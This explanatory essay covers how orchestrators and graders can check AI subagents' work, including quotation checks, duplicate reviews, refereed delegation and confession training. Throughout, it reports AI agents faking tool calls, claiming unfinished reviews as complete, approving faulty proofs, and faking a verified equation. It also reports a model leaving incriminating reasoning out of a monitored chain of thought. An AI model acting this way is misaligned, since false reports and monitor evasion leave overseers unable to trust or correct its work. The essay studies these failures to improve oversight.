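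A subagent could compute all 20 hashes with one command without reading any of the files. It could also use a search to get a line from each one.

Exact quotation would also help with another problem in OverclaimBench. Some agents approved a faulty proof and, in their reports, restated the faulty step in its correct form. If they had been required to copy the step word for word, a program could have compared the quotation with the proof and found the mismatch.

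Evidence should come from the software rather than the agents wherever possible, because agents can fake it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Twenty of these entries, at 40 tokens each, would add only 800 tokens to the report, and a program could check them without putting them in the orchestrator's context window.

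Evidence of careful reading is harder to get. One option is to plant a few faults in the files and count how many the subagent reports. At the detection rates in OverclaimBench, a subagent that had read everything would report about three of four faults on average, while one that had missed all the relevant lines would usually report none. However, someone would have to make the faults realistic and remove them afterwards, and a model that recognised them might look for planted faults instead of real ones.

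### Doing the work twice

An orchestrator could also give the same 20 files to two subagents that can't see each other's work. If only one reports a fault in file 14, the orchestrator can read the relevant lines and decide which subagent is right. This roughly doubles the work of the review, and it helps only if the two subagents make different mistakes.

In Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, if two subagents were both wrong on 10% of questions, they would give the same wrong answer on 6% of all questions, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal those errors.

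Letting agents discuss a question before answering can make this worse, because models tend to move towards the majority's answer. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent answer before seeing the others' answers.

In a security review, comparing two subagents' reports also misses anything that neither mentions. If both subagents skip the same eight files because their names look unimportant, the reports will agree.

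### Settling a dispute by checking one step

In refereed delegation, two parties run exactly the same program, and a referee can settle a disagreement between them without repeating all the work. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed a version for ordinary computer programs, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to machine learning.

Suppose a client pays two companies to run a program with a million steps, and they return different answers. Both started from the same state, which is everything in the program's memory, and ended in different ones. So there must be a step where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. To find it, a referee asks both companies for a hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes differ, the first half contains such a step, and if they match, the second half does. Each question halves the range, so about 20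 questions are enough. The referee then runs that one step and compares the result with both companies' claims.

The client gets the right answer as long as one company is honest, even if the client doesn't know beforehand which one. The honest company has the correct state at every step. At the disputed step, both companies accept the same starting state, so the referee's result matches the honest company's and shows that the other's is wrong. If both companies cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one but may accept the other's wrong answer. If they return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the referee doesn't check it.

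*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version in which the referee works from hashes and a log of the few memory entries that the disputed step reads or changes, so it doesn't need a copy of the whole state.

Even one training step of a language model is a lot of work for a referee with little computing power, and the state can take up many gigabytes. Verde first narrows the dispute to one training step, then to a single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The companies save hashes at intervals during training and later rerun only the disputed stretch in more detail. With 20 checkpoints at each level, this adds less than 6% to the original work.

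#### Why the steps have to be reproducible

The method works only if two honest companies get exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that kept three significant digits, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 would give 0.4, but 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.4) would give 0, because the machine would round −999.6 to −1,000. Different chips often add numbers in different orders, so two honest companies could get different results, and the referee would wrongly blame one of them.

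Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the calculations, which slows them down. On one data-centre chip, it added 98% to the time needed to run a model with 8 billion parameters. If two companies each do the work, they use about four times as much computing as one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that the total is generally under ten times. Their software handles only programs that run on a single graphics chip, whereas large models often run on many.

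A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second company. The company that runs the program produces a short mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly, which the client can easily check. But in February 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing the proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program. For a model with only 125 million parameters, proving a single pass took over a minute. Some proofs also keep the underlying data secret, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest them for sensitive work.

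#### What a correct computation leaves open

Either method could expose a company that bills for one model and runs a cheaper one. But refereed delegation requires both companies to have the model's weights, which the developers of closed models don't release.

Neither method shows whether the model did a good job. If a model stops after 12 files and reports that it has reviewed 20, two honest companies running it with the same inputs and settings will produce the same false report. A cryptographic proof would confirm only that the model wrote the report.

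Refereed delegation also doesn't suit two subagents that review the files in their own ways, because they may take different steps from the start without either making a mistake. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies the related problem of how a weak verifier could use two competing parties to check the properties of a model it can't see inside, since the known protocols didn't seem to apply directly.

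### Training agents to admit failure

Many of these safeguards would be unnecessary if the second subagent had reported that it had read only 12 files. Training can make false reports less likely, but the reward for an admission is hard to set. In the earlier example of a grader that catches one false report in 10, a false claim earns 0.9 points on average and finishing a long task earns 0.7. An admission would have to earn more than 0.9 to be a better choice than the false claim, and the agent would then score higher by admitting it hadn't finished than by finishing.

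Better detection can solve this. If the grader caught half of all false reports, a false claim would earn 0.5 on average. An honest admission rewarded at 0.6 would then earn more than a false claim but less than finishing the task.

A grader can safely reward a model for admitting that it couldn't do an impossible task, because the admission doesn't replace work the model should have done. OpenAI trained models this way after o3's false claims, but in OverclaimBench, where the tasks were possible, the later GPT-5.6 models still hid most of the gaps in their work. Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks therefore didn't solve the problem on possible ones. Whether it helped at all is unclear, because there was no version of the same models without this training to compare.

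When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new replies in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented its work as complete about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol more often took actions that a user would strongly object to. It also still made false reports, such as writing in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when its script had just assigned the expected answer.

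GPT-6 Astra did much better than Sol in September 2026. On coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen to provoke false reports, Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as Sol. When a search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to mention this a tenth as often. OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, so it is unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from rewarding admissions.

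Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misconduct in simulated coding sessions, but some of this drop could come from misconduct that OpenAI's monitor missed. The monitor examines the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The tests of coding reports and the search tool are more reliable on this point because they judge the final message.

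#### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting that it left work unfinished, without rewarding the unfinished work. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists its instructions and says whether it followed each one. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the main answer.

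In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong, and it admitted in its confession that it hadn't followed the instruction. In the 40-file review, the subagent might confess that it had read only 12 of its 20 files.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess could be much higher. For example, if it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

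In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool. The model's main answers became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the grader.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and had not tried it at large scale when it published the results. When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. A subagent could fail to confess for the same reason if the software had replaced the record of its work with a misleading summary. Even if the confession is accurate, the eight files remain unread until the orchestrator assigns them again.
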